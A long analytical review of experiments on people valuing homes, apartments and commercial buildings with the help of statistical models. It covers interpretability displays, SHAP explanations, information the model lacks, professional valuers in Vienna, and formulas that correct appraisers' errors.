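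But if the amount of information were the whole cause, people should also have missed the traps more often with eight visible coefficients than with two, and the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features there. A visible formula may also make a wrong value look justified. Someone who reads that three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to $1,050,000 has a reason for the $1.5 million valuation, and may accept it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more once they understood it. The notice would help under this explanation too, because it gives people a reason to doubt the figure. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because nobody measured what participants looked at.

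Making the notice work would be harder in practice. The researchers knew which apartments the model would value badly and put the notice only on those. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but it would also flag some unusual homes that the first model values well. No participant received a false warning, so the experiment doesn't show how often false warnings would lead people to make good valuations worse.

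A detector of unusual records would also miss many wrong ones, since a record that leaves out a second bathroom looks perfectly normal.

### From the experiment to a reviewer's desk

The participants were laypeople paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. A professional valuer would probably find the three-bathroom apartment odd whatever the display showed. The later experiments reused the same model and apartments, except that the second used lower prices and the fourth added another trap. These experiments are good evidence that the effect is real for this model, but weaker evidence that it would appear with another.

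Participants also could not correct an input; they could only override the model's value. A reviewer able to correct inputs might see three bathrooms in 726 square feet, suspect a typing error, check the floor plan and change the record to one bathroom, after which the formula would give $816,000. The experiments also presented the record as true, so the error lay in the model's pricing, whereas the usual argument for human review is mostly about wrong records. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* makes clear that "detecting" a mistake meant only giving a more accurate figure. Participants did not have to know what had gone wrong, as they would to correct an input.

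Coefficients, which are the same for every apartment, also differ from SHAP values. With the ten practice apartments as the average, the SHAP breakdown for the three-bathroom apartment is:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | $1,062,000 |
| Bathrooms | +$630,000 |
| Floor area | −$176,000 |
| Model's value | $1,516,000 |

In a breakdown of the model's estimate, an extra $630,000 for bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment would be easy to notice, perhaps easier than a coefficient of $350,000. But the breakdown might also reassure people, as the formula may have done. Participants never saw one, so the experiments do not show which would happen.

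The visible formula did help the researchers find an error. They designed the traps by looking at the coefficients and seeing that the model would greatly overprice extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. An analyst who studies a model before anyone uses it has time to think about where it will fail, and can test it on as many odd apartments as they like. That is a good reason to keep models inspectable, even if a person who reviews fifty valuations a day is better off without the coefficients on screen.

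### Real-estate professionals and SHAP values

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested SHAP values on 153 people from the German real-estate industry. The experts estimated the asking price per square metre of apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district. One group worked alone, another saw a model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values. Before and after the estimation task, all of them stated how much they thought each feature raised or lowered the price.

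Experts who had seen only predictions changed these beliefs by about €165 per feature on average, no more than experts who had seen nothing. Those who had also seen SHAP values changed them by €299, toward the SHAP values. Experts adjusted about 50% more in response to a SHAP value when it agreed with their earlier belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When they had been confident in that belief, they adjusted about three times as much in response to an agreeing SHAP value as to a conflicting one.

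The experts then valued one more apartment, without help, in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. Their average estimates per square metre were:

| What the experts had seen for Frankfurt and Cologne | Few Green voters in the district | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No model | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

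The SHAP values had linked a large number of Green voters to higher prices in the two western cities, and the experts applied this pattern to Chemnitz, where nobody had shown that it held. The evidence is weaker for the district with many Green voters. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups' estimates.

This study suggests that the learning seen in the New York pilot also happens to professionals, but it did not test whether they catch errors, because no one planted any. That learning could also make it less useful to combine their judgment with the model's, because an expert who adopts the model's view of what a balcony is worth will tend to make the model's mistakes. Bauer and colleagues did not measure whether the experts' errors became more like the model's.

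Explanations can also lead people to override a model too often. In the other study in the same paper, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest with borrowers, and some of them saw a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Those who also saw how much each of the borrower's personality traits had contributed to the prediction made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw the prediction alone. Most of this drop came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. People already distrusted them, and the explanation confirmed that competitiveness counted against repayment. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with the explanation often let competitiveness outweigh the prediction, which already took it into account. They overruled the model in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for people without the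 explanation.

### Other kinds of explanation

If lists of coefficients and SHAP values do little to help people find errors, a different format might do better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with a model, and compared three explanation formats with a control group that got no explanation. Feature importance scores, the format closest to SHAP values, made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did a counterfactual, which describes a change to the house that would have led to a different prediction. People were significantly more accurate than the control group only when the counterfactual gave a range for each feature instead of a single figure.

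Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the three formats, so their results support a weaker conclusion than their claim that ranges are clearly superior. The benefit also disappeared once the model's prediction and explanation were off the screen. When people could choose between their own estimate and the model's, those who had seen ranges chose the model more often. That was usually the better choice in this experiment, where people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it would be a drawback if the model had overvalued an apartment by half a million dollars.

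Valuers usually justify a price with comparables, which are similar homes with known prices, adjusted for the differences. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to explain a model's estimates. Their display changes a comparable one feature at a time until it matches the home under review, showing how much the model's estimate moves at each step. In an experiment with 330 laypeople on house prices and salaries, people who saw these steps made smaller errors than people who saw comparables with no adjustments, a regression formula, or simpler adjustments. Accuracy was highest with two or three comparables and fell with a fourth. In earlier interviews, some participants called the step-by-step table overwhelming.

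The format could help people notice when a model badly misprices a New York apartment. If the comparable were the practice apartment that sold for $849,000, one step would subtract $24,000 for the smaller floor area and the next would add $700,000 for two bathrooms. One of the five real-estate professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that a very large adjustment is questionable and suggests that the comparable is not similar enough. Another objected to the intermediate steps because they are hypothetical homes with no market price. However, nobody has tried the format on apartments that a model gets badly wrong. Every group in the experiment also saw comparables, so it did not measure how much better comparables are than a valuation alone.

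For catching errors, it may matter more that comparables have already sold, so the display can show the model's value for each one next to its actual price. One interview participant noticed that the model had valued all the comparables below their prices, and raised their own estimate accordingly. Coefficients and SHAP values don't provide this evidence about the model's mistakes. The comparison helps only when the errors go the same way. Another participant saw some values that were too high and others that were too low, and found it difficult to infer anything from them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead highlights the SHAP values that reflect information people lack.

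## House prices when the person knows something the model does not

People in the New York experiments had almost no information about an apartment that the model lacked. A reviewer who has walked through a house can have such information, and this is the main reason to expect a person to improve on an accurate model. Three experiments on house prices have tested this idea by controlling what information the people and the model each received.

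### A photograph the model never saw

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model on houses for sale in southern California, with asking prices from $195,000 to $2 million. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers gave it each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but withheld the house's photograph.

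They then asked people recruited online to value 15 detached houses. About half of the participants saw the same five facts as the model, and the rest also saw a photograph of the outside. The researchers told them that the model had no photographs. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's value with a range around it, and then gave a final estimate. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the experiment, reproduces a screen showing a three-bedroom house in Lakewood that the model valued at $693,037, with a range from $375,807 to $966,721.

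The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the error in dollars, for the 101 participants whose answers the researchers kept.

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person after seeing the model's value | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The photograph reduced people's own errors by 20%, though they were still less accurate than the model. After they had also seen the model's value, their errors were about 9% smaller than the model's. Without the photograph, the gain over the model was only $2,985, which could be chance. The result with the photograph is complementarity, since people and the model were more accurate together than either was alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, by contrast, adding a person to an AI that was better than the person made the result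 worse on average.

The result is more likely to hold for other people than for other houses, because the statistical test compares the participants with a fixed number, the model's average error on these 15 houses. The model might have done better on a different 15. Its average error was also large, about 23% of the average asking price in the data, which left plenty of room for a photograph to improve the estimates. The prices were asking prices, set by someone who had seen the house, and a photograph of a smart front garden may be a better guide to the asking price than to the sale price.

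### How much of the potential people used

Hemmer and colleagues separate the improvement that was possible from the improvement that people achieved. The possible improvement on each house is how much closer the person's first estimate was to the price than the model's value, or zero if it was no closer. The average over all houses is how much someone would reduce the model's average error by always taking the closer figure.

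Suppose the model values the invented house at $375,000, the reviewer's first estimate is $410,000, and the reviewer settles on $385,000. If the house sells for $400,000, the model is off by $25,000 and the first estimate by $10,000, so the potential is $15,000. The final figure is off by $15,000, so the reviewer realises $10,000 of that potential. If the house sells for $370,000 instead, the model is closer than the first estimate, so there is no potential, and the reviewer's adjustment adds $10,000 to the model's error.

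| Average per house | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Potential gain from always taking the closer figure | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Part of the potential that people realised | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Other changes, mostly for the worse | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Net gain over the model | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The photograph increased the potential by 44%, and the share of it that people realised rose from 34% to 45%, so the amount they realised nearly doubled. Hemmer and colleagues had considered that this share might not rise, because people who believed they had more information than the model might pay less attention to it.

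The losses hardly changed, however. With or without a photograph, people moved away from the model on houses where it had been more accurate than they were, which made their valuations about $12,000 less accurate per house on average. Seeing the house did not help them leave a good valuation alone, but it made their good adjustments valuable enough to outweigh the bad ones.

### Reminding people what the model lacks

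Reviewers may not know which of their facts the model lacks. In earlier field research, workers who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were unsure what information their model already had. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested whether it helps to tell people which information the model lacks.

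In one experiment, 664 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, with the help of a linear regression. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the model used only five. The three it lacked were the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating out of ten for the quality of the material and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the price after each one, and then valued 12 more without feedback. One group received no notice about the missing features. Another read a notice once, before the practice round. A third read the notice and then saw the three features highlighted on every house.

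The researchers also made sure that nobody could succeed by always going higher than the model. The missing features would have raised the model's valuation for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half.

Holstein and colleagues measured how well the model's value and the three missing features together accounted for each group's estimates. With constant reminders, the unexplained variation fell by almost half. All of this drop came from the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Some experienced participants in the other groups had dismissed the model, and one wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". With constant reminders, experienced participants more often started from the model's value and adjusted it. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the quality rating.

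The change in method did not clearly improve accuracy. The table shows how much closer people's estimates were to the sale price than the model's, on average.

| Notice about the missing features | Advantage over the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, before practice | $15,560 |
| Once, then on every house | $20,226 |

Overall, neither kind of notice made a significant difference. Among less experienced participants, the single notice significantly increased the error. It seems to have led them to distrust the model and raise their estimates in general, without showing them which ones needed raising.

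Most people probably did not need the notice. When asked how they had made their estimates, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features. There were only eight features, and the practice round showed people where the model went wrong. Holstein and colleagues suggest that reminders may matter more where the record is long and feedback is slow, which is true of most property review. The experiment shows that people improved on the model's values, but it had no group that worked without the model, so it cannot show whether the model improved people's own estimates.

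Knowing that a feature is missing from the model does not tell a reviewer how much to adjust for it. One participant described a sensible method, to assume that the model's value was for an average house and then move up or down, but the reviewer has to know which average applies. A model that includes the year of construction already prices a new house as if it had the usual finish for new houses. Suppose that each point of the quality rating is worth $15,000, that the average rating is 6 for all houses and that it is 7 for new ones. A new house with a rating of 8 should be valued at $15,000 more than the model's estimate, but a reviewer who compares it with the overall average will add $30,000.

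Holstein and colleagues call this mistake double counting. In their data, heating type carried the greatest risk of it. Heating predicts prices well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because other features already conveyed most of that information. The researchers saw no sign that participants double counted, and only 4% mentioned heating. But 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, so participants had little reason to think about it.

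### When the model has the extra information

The experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gave the private information to the model instead. Each of 421 participants estimated the prices of 12 Ames houses from six features, then revised the estimates on a second pass that also showed a model's value for each house. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality rating, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their numbers so that they meant nothing to participants.

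About half of the participants worked with a model that used all six features, and the rest worked with one that used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the inputs of the six-feature model until the two were about equally accurate, with MAPEs of 14.3% and 14.5%.

Two equally accurate models can differ in how much they add to a person's judgment. To measure this, the researchers trained one algorithm to predict prices from people's unaided estimates, and another to predict them from those estimates and the model's valuation. The drop in error from the first algorithm to the second is how much the model would help someone who combined the two ideally. This method resembles the regression that finds the best weights for two valuations, but it lets the weights vary. The drop was 4.6 percentage points for the six-feature model and 2.0 for the four-feature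 model.

The researchers then used the same idea to build an explanation, a version of SHAP values that divides this gain among the features instead of dividing the prediction. It changes the SHAP formula only by replacing the expected prediction from a set of features with the improvement that an ideal combiner, who already has people's estimates, would get from that prediction. A large floor area can therefore have a large SHAP value and almost no information value, because people have already allowed for it.

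Some participants saw an on-screen table of ordinary SHAP values in dollars, with highlights on the features that contributed a substantial gain. Others saw the SHAP values without highlights, or no explanation. The results table shows how many percentage points people's average percentage error fell when they revised their unaided estimates.

| Display | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
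| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP values with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights improved the result by about one point compared with either alternative, and both differences were significant. SHAP values alone made no apparent difference, much as showing the coefficients had not helped in New York. With the four-feature model, the people who saw highlights improved the least. Highlights may do harm when there is little to highlight.

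Across all three displays, the average reduction was 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature model, a difference that was not significant. Without the highlights, the six-feature model did not help people more, even though it could have helped them over twice as much. People seem to need some sign of where the extra information is before they can use it.

A lender that wanted such a display would first need to collect unaided estimates from its own reviewers for houses that later sold, because the highlights depend on what people miss. It can't collect these estimates if its reviewers always see the model's value first.

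### Did the teams beat the model?

All of these reductions are measured against people working alone, so people using the model could gain 6.94 points and still do worse than the model by itself. In the same study, people shown the six-feature model with highlights gave final estimates that differed from the model's value by an average of 30.3% of the sale price. The model's value differed from the sale price by an average of 14.3%. If the model was about as accurate as usual on the houses these people saw, their average error was at least the difference between those two figures, 16%, which is larger than the model's.

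So with the display that improved most on the unaided person, the team was probably still less accurate than the model. A few wild estimates raise the team's average error considerably. A quarter of the final estimates were within 3% of the model's value and three quarters were within about 25%, so a typical participant may have done better than the average suggests. For the other displays, the same arithmetic gives a minimum error far below the model's, so the team could have done better or worse than the model.

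### Learning when to ask

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used these data to train a system that decides when to consult the person, rather than to improve what the person sees. The system starts with the person's first estimate and the values from both models. It has nine options. It can use any of these three figures unchanged, or it can ask the person to revise their estimate after seeing one of the two models with one of the three displays. A neural network predicts the error of each option for the case at hand, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted error.

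If the system had to use the same option every time, its best choice was one of the models alone, even when revisions cost nothing. That model's average error was 13.35%. Choosing case by case reduced the error to 10.53%, and the system sent only 2.8% of cases for revision.

Those few revisions contributed almost nothing. When Gao and colleagues set the penalty for revisions so high that the system never used one, the error was 10.56%. Nearly all of the improvement came from choosing well among three figures already available. The effect of revisions is the least certain part of the result, because the researchers had to simulate them. Each participant in the original experiment had seen only one model and one display, so nobody knows how the same person would have revised after seeing a different model or display.

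The system still needs people because it always receives the person's first estimate, which is one of its options and also a clue to whether the models are right. Gao and colleagues count the cost of a revision but not of that first estimate. For a lender, however, an appraiser's independent valuation costs much more than a second look.

The improvement may also be smaller on new houses. Gao and colleagues tested the system on 87 participants who were not in the training data, but the houses they valued could have been. The released data contain more than 5,000 pairs of estimates for only 240 houses, so most of the test houses probably appeared in training too. The network could then have learned which model did better on a particular house, which would not help a lender value a new one.

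### If the model sees the photograph too

In the photograph experiment and the one with reminders, people had private information only because the researchers withheld recorded data from the model. A lender has no reason to withhold such data. When Holstein and colleagues gave their regression the three missing features, its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 80.6%. They used this fuller model only to select houses, and did not report whether people working with the weaker model could match it. Hemmer and colleagues likewise compared their participants only with a model that had no photograph.

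Current models can read both listing descriptions and photographs, so the $15,071 gain in California is better attributed to the photograph than to the person who saw it. A model given the same photograph could achieve some or all of that gain. A visit still reveals facts that a listing leaves out, partly because sellers choose which rooms to photograph.

People could also improve on a model's answers without private information, if they interpret the same picture differently. Hemmer and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 144 people identified objects in distorted images with help from a classifier that saw the same images. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time, the classifier 27%, and the two together 25%. The researchers then trained another classifier to do well on images that people find hard. On the 15 images tested, it made as many mistakes as the ordinary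 classifier, but on different images, and people who worked with it were wrong 15% of the time. The researchers had chosen those 15 images partly because the two classifiers failed on different ones, so the gain might be smaller on an ordinary set of images.

Reading chest X-rays is closer to the work of a professional valuer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* compares five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart trouble. Each model's predictions and the reports contained information that the other lacked, so an ideal method of combining them would use both.

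Real people fall short of the ideal when they combine a model's predictions with their own judgment. The same paper applies its measure to an experiment in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people had seen the model's prediction, their final judgments contained about 30%, which was about twice as much as their unaided judgments but less than half as much as the model's predictions alone.

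Whether an expert helps can also vary with the question, even when the expert and the model use the same image. Gao and colleagues analysed the probabilities that 159 radiologists gave for two kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. They scored each probability by how close it came to the reference diagnosis, with 1 as a perfect score. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the model alone scored 0.697 and radiologists who had seen its prediction scored 0.771. For abnormalities around the heart, the model alone scored 0.768 and radiologists who had seen its prediction scored 0.743. The test used only 65 X-rays, so the exact scores are uncertain. But a lender whose model uses photographs should probably expect something similar. It should probably measure the reviewer's contribution separately for different kinds of house, because the same reviewer might improve the model's values for run-down houses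 and worsen them for freshly painted ones.

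## Professional valuers working with a model in Vienna

Most participants in the house-price experiments were laypeople. *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis* (Kmen, Navratil and colleagues, 2026) tested professionals, who valued real apartments at their own desks. The abstract concludes that the experts were most accurate when they worked with the model, but the average errors suggest the opposite. When the researchers excluded the apartments that the model valued worst, most experts were more accurate with it, but a few made errors so large that the average still did not improve.

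### Thirteen experts, fifteen apartments

The researchers trained the model, which uses boosted trees, on 21,736 sales of newly built apartments in Vienna between 2018 and 2022. It predicts the price per square metre from 165 features. Most describe the location, such as the distance to the nearest subway station or the number of restaurants within walking distance. Floor area is the only interior detail in the data, as Kmen, Navratil and Giannopoulos explain in *When Today's Accuracy Fails Tomorrow* (2026).

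A good valuer should be able to add something to a model's estimates. *Location, Location, Location* (Kmen, Navratil and Giannopoulos, 2024) describes a building where an earlier model's errors averaged only 1% over 26 sales but ranged from −25% to +26% for individual apartments. A valuer who knows which apartments have a view might be able to explain part of that range.

The 13 experts (seven appraisers and six agents) all came from one company. The nine senior experts had an average of 15 years' experience. Everyone valued the same 15 apartments, which had sold in the second half of 2023. The researchers chose the apartments without looking at the prices and left out any that the experts had handled before.

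Each expert valued five apartments in each of three ways, and the order of the three varied from person to person. For one set of apartments, they had only the model's data, in tables and graphs. For another, they used their normal methods, with the address on Google Maps, nearby sales from 2022 and the district's price history. They could not open databases of sale prices, because they would have found the answers there. For the remaining set, they had all of this information plus the model's estimate.

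The researchers told the experts that this estimate came from a human expert and had an average error margin of ±15%. They wanted to keep attitudes toward AI from affecting the results, and they revealed the truth afterwards.

The experts had one advantage over the model. They did the test in May 2024, when a valuer working in Vienna would have known that the boom was over, whereas the model's data stopped at the end of 2022. Austria's central bank, OeNB (2024), reports that prices of new apartments in the city rose by 11.6% in 2022 and by 2.5% in 2023. Statistics Austria (2024) recorded a fall of 3.7% for 2023.

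### The average errors

| What the experts had | Model's average error | Experts' average error | Estimates closer to the price than the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's data only | 10.5% | 18.3% | 37% |
| Their own methods | 9.1% | 11.7% | 46% |
| Their own methods and the model's estimate | 13.8% | roughly 12% to 16% | 55% |

The range in the last row is inferred from the published results for the five apartments and from the researchers' statement that the gap between experts and model was smallest there. At any value in that range, the experts' average error was higher with the model's estimate than without it. They also came within 15% of the price in fewer cases, 36 of 65 with the estimate compared with 45 of 65 using only their own methods.

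The experts might have done just as badly on the last set without the model's estimate, because each set contained different apartments and the last was harder, at least for the model. But the figures don't support the claim that the joint approach was the most accurate.

The last column looks more favourable, with the share of estimates that beat the model rising steadily to 55%, but this is weak evidence. An expert who has seen the model's figure can beat it by moving one euro in the right direction, so someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to go slightly up or down would beat it about half the time. The narrow gap between the experts' average error and the model's is also weak evidence, because an expert who copied the model's figure would have no gap at all.

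The 18.3% in the first row probably understates what the experts know. Valuers don't normally work from unemployment rates and counts of road junctions, and the experts rated the social statistics the least helpful part of that data. When they used their own methods, they came within three percentage points of the model.

### When the model was badly wrong

The results for the five apartments in the joint set show where the experts improved on the model. The model's errors for the first and fourth apartments follow from its published averages.

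| Apartment | Model's error | Experts within 5% of the price | Experts within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21%, too low | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2.5% | 4 | 10 |
| Third | 9.2% | 6 | 13 |
| Fourth | 4.5% | 6 | 9 |
| Fifth | 31.5%, too high | 2 | 2 |

The third apartment is the best example of experts and the model working well together. The model's valuation was moderately wrong and needed an adjustment of about a tenth, and six experts got within 5% of the price.

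The experts' estimates for the first apartment clustered around 20% below the sale price, close to the model's error, and no expert moved more than 15% from the model's figure. If the apartment sold for €8,000 per square metre, the model's estimate would have been about €6,300. An expert would have had to raise that by 27% to reach the sale price, and raising it by the full 15% would have given only €7,240, more than 9% too low.

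The experts may have taken the stated margin as a limit, although it was described as an average. If errors follow a bell curve, a model with an average error of 15% is off by more than 15% about two times in five. Anyone who shows reviewers such a margin should probably tell them how often the error exceeds it.

Anchoring is another likely reason. In the set where the experts used only their own methods, the model undervalued one apartment by almost 19%. The experts, who did not see the model's figure, also all valued it too low, but more than half were closer to the price than the model was, and six came within 15% of it. The comparison is loose because this was not the apartment that the model badly undervalued in the joint set. Kmen and colleagues also point out that the apartment in the joint set came first, when the experts may have been reluctant to argue.

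The fifth apartment had sold for an unusually low price. The group had examined similar sales in *Location, Location, Location* and often could not tell from the records why the prices were so low. Kmen and colleagues mention distress sales and agreements with existing tenants as possible causes that rarely become public. If something similar happened here, the model's figure may have been a reasonable market value but a bad prediction of the price. Two junior experts cut the estimate by more than 15% and came within 5% of the price. They may have known something or been lucky, and one of them, Expert 5, had just valued the fourth apartment 72% too high.

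### Ten large departures

In the joint set, experts changed the model's estimate by more than 15% ten times. Eight of these changes made the valuation less accurate. The two that improved it were the ones on the fifth apartment.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a change in the right direction brings an estimate closer to the price only if the change is less than twice the error. A change of more than 15% can therefore help only when the model is wrong by more than about 7.5%. On the second and fourth apartments, where the model was within 5% of the price, a change that large was bound to move the estimate further away.

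The experts mostly made these changes on the wrong apartments. At least seven of the ten were among the 39 estimates for the second, third and fourth apartments, where the model's error was below 10%. At most three were among the 26 estimates for the first and fifth, where a large change was needed. Three people made those seven changes, and two of them had been very accurate with their own methods.

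Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that laypeople corrected a model's mistakes too little on odd apartments and interfered too much on ordinary ones. The Vienna experts did something similar despite knowing far more, although a sample of 13 people and five apartments is too small to show how common this is among valuers.

### Taking out the outliers

To compare the experts' own methods with the joint approach at equal difficulty, Kmen and colleagues removed two apartments from each set. From the joint set they removed the first and fifth. From the own-methods set they removed the one with the 19% error and the one with the model's second-worst estimate, which was only about 10% off, judging by the published averages. This left three apartments in each set and brought the model's average error to about 5.5% in both.

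| After the removal | Own methods | With the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average error | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Experts' mean error | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Experts' median error | 9.8% | 4.8% |

With the model's estimate, the experts' mean error rose slightly, but their median error halved. Eight of the 13 experts had a lower error with the estimate than without it. Six of those eight ended with errors between 2.9% and 4.6%, and the other two with errors of 8.2% and 9.6%.

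Experts 3, 5, 10 and 13 pulled up the group's mean error with the model's estimate. Their average error rose from 5.1% with their own methods to 19.9% with the model's, while that of the other nine fell from 11.0% to 5.1%. Expert 5's 72% error alone adds almost two percentage points to the group's mean.

The halved median exaggerates how much a typical expert gained, because a different expert is in the middle of each ranking. The median of the 13 individual changes is an improvement of only 1.1 points.

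Chance probably accounts for some of the changes too. Each expert's figure is based on only three apartments. Expert 13's average error of 1.5% with the usual methods was likely to rise, and Expert 8's 17.7% was likely to fall, whatever the researchers did next. If the model's estimate had made no difference and each expert had been equally likely to do better or worse, eight or more of the 13 would have improved about 29% of the time.

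The mean error matters more to a lender than the median, because a loan against an apartment valued 72% too high can cost a great deal. The median expert's error of 4.8% is slightly better than the model's, but the mean of 9.6% is much worse. If the company had used the model's value in place of the seven large changes on these three apartments, the mean would have dropped to about 5.7%, roughly the same as the model's. But that rule would also have discarded the two good corrections on the fifth apartment. It would make more sense to ask for a second opinion on any change that large, since software can measure how far a valuation is from the model's before anyone knows the price.

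Removing the outliers also removes the cases that best justify paying a reviewer. A lender can't remove them in practice, because it learns which estimates were outliers only when the apartments sell. An error of 5.4% is also unusually low for this kind of model. When Kmen and colleagues tested a similar model over many years of Viennese sales, its average error one year ahead was 15.7%. The joint set before the outliers were removed, with a model error of 13.8%, was closer to ordinary conditions.

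### What the experts could not do

The experts could only override the model, not correct its inputs. They had no explanation of its estimate, and by the time they saw it, they no longer had the model's full data, so nobody could trace a bad valuation to a wrong fact.

The valuers probably had few wrong facts to find, because the researchers had checked every sale by hand and excluded those where the price included furniture, a cellar or a subsidy. This allows a clean comparison of valuation errors, but it removes much of what reviewers are supposed to catch.

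The experts also believed the figure came from a colleague, and it is hard to say which way this affected them. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, asked appraisers to value a plot of industrial land and showed some of them an anonymous expert's earlier figure. The valuations of those who saw it leaned toward it, but not by a statistically significant amount. Valuers might trust a model less than a colleague, especially if the model's figure comes without an explanation. One of the property professionals Zhang and colleagues interviewed "would not trust an AI prediction without any explanations".

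In Vienna, the experts rated the supplied estimate as the least useful information in the joint set, behind nearby sales, the price history, the facts about the apartment and their own research. But they stayed close to the estimate for the first apartment, even though it was badly wrong. Reviewers may not accurately report how much a model influences them.

The experts also agreed most closely on that apartment, even though nearly all of their valuations were far too low. *Artificial intelligence in real estate valuation* (Müller and Lausberg, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 28 people appraised an apartment with either an AI-supported tool or a conventional spreadsheet. Those with the AI tool worked faster and differed less from one another, but were about as accurate as the rest. A lender that shows two reviewers the same estimate before asking for their opinions may get two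 similar figures and learn very little from the second.

Kmen and colleagues did not test a formula that averages the experts' valuations with the model's. The estimates that the experts made with their own methods would suit such a test, because they made them without seeing the model's values. The experts' average error was 11.7% and the model's was 9.1%, so an equal-weight average would beat the model if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.5. The model and all 13 experts undervalued one apartment, which suggests that the correlation could be higher than that. Anyone can calculate it from the individual estimates, model values and sale prices, which are public in *Dataset Evaluating Human–Machine Collaboration through a Comparative Analysis* (2025).

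## Formulas that combine expert and model: commercial buildings, paintings and shares

In Vienna, the experts set the final value of every apartment. A lender could instead ask the expert for a figure and use a formula to produce the final value. Researchers have tried this with commercial buildings, paintings and shares, using far more cases than an experiment could provide. The experts were doing their normal jobs and did not know that anyone would correct their figures.

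### Commercial buildings: predicting the appraiser's error

Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals*, studied 12,956 American offices, shops, apartment blocks and industrial buildings that institutional investors such as pension funds sold between 1997 and early 2021. The owners report to an index that requires an appraisal of every building at least once a quarter, so each building should have had a recent professional valuation to compare with its sale price.

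For 47% of the buildings, however, the last appraisal before the sale was identical to the sale price, because the buyer and seller had already agreed on a price and the owner had recorded it as the market value. Using these appraisals would have made nearly half of the errors zero and the appraisers look about twice as accurate as they were. Deppner and colleagues instead used the appraisal from one quarter earlier, about six months before the sale, and dropped 587 buildings for which even that figure matched the price. After they also removed incomplete records and outliers, 7,133 buildings remained.

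The method is boosting with the appraiser in place of the first tree:

1. For each building, subtract the logarithm of the appraised value from the logarithm of the sale price. For small gaps, the result is close to the percentage error, so a building that sold for 5% more than its appraisal scores about 0.05.
2. Train boosted trees to predict this gap from 50 facts about the building, its location and the market.
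3. For a building that the trees have not seen, raise or lower the appraisal by the predicted percentage.

Suppose an appraiser values a warehouse at $20 million, and the trees predict from similar buildings that it will sell for 6% more. The corrected value is $21.2 million. If appraisers' errors were random, the trees could not predict them and the correction would not help.

Deppner and colleagues trained the trees on nine tenths of the buildings and tested them on the rest, then repeated this with different groups until every building had been in the test group. The table shows the errors as percentages of the valuation, not the sale price.

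| Property type | Buildings | Appraisers' mean error | Mean after correction | Appraisers' median error | Median after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments | 1,904 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Industrial | 2,337 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Offices | 2,056 | 11.7% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Retail | 836 | 11.5% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| All | 7,133 | 11.1% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 6.6% |

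The correction explained about a quarter of the variation in the appraisers' errors and removed most of their bias. Appraisals lag behind the market, so buildings sold for about 5% more than their appraisals on average when prices were rising, and for 20% less in 2009.

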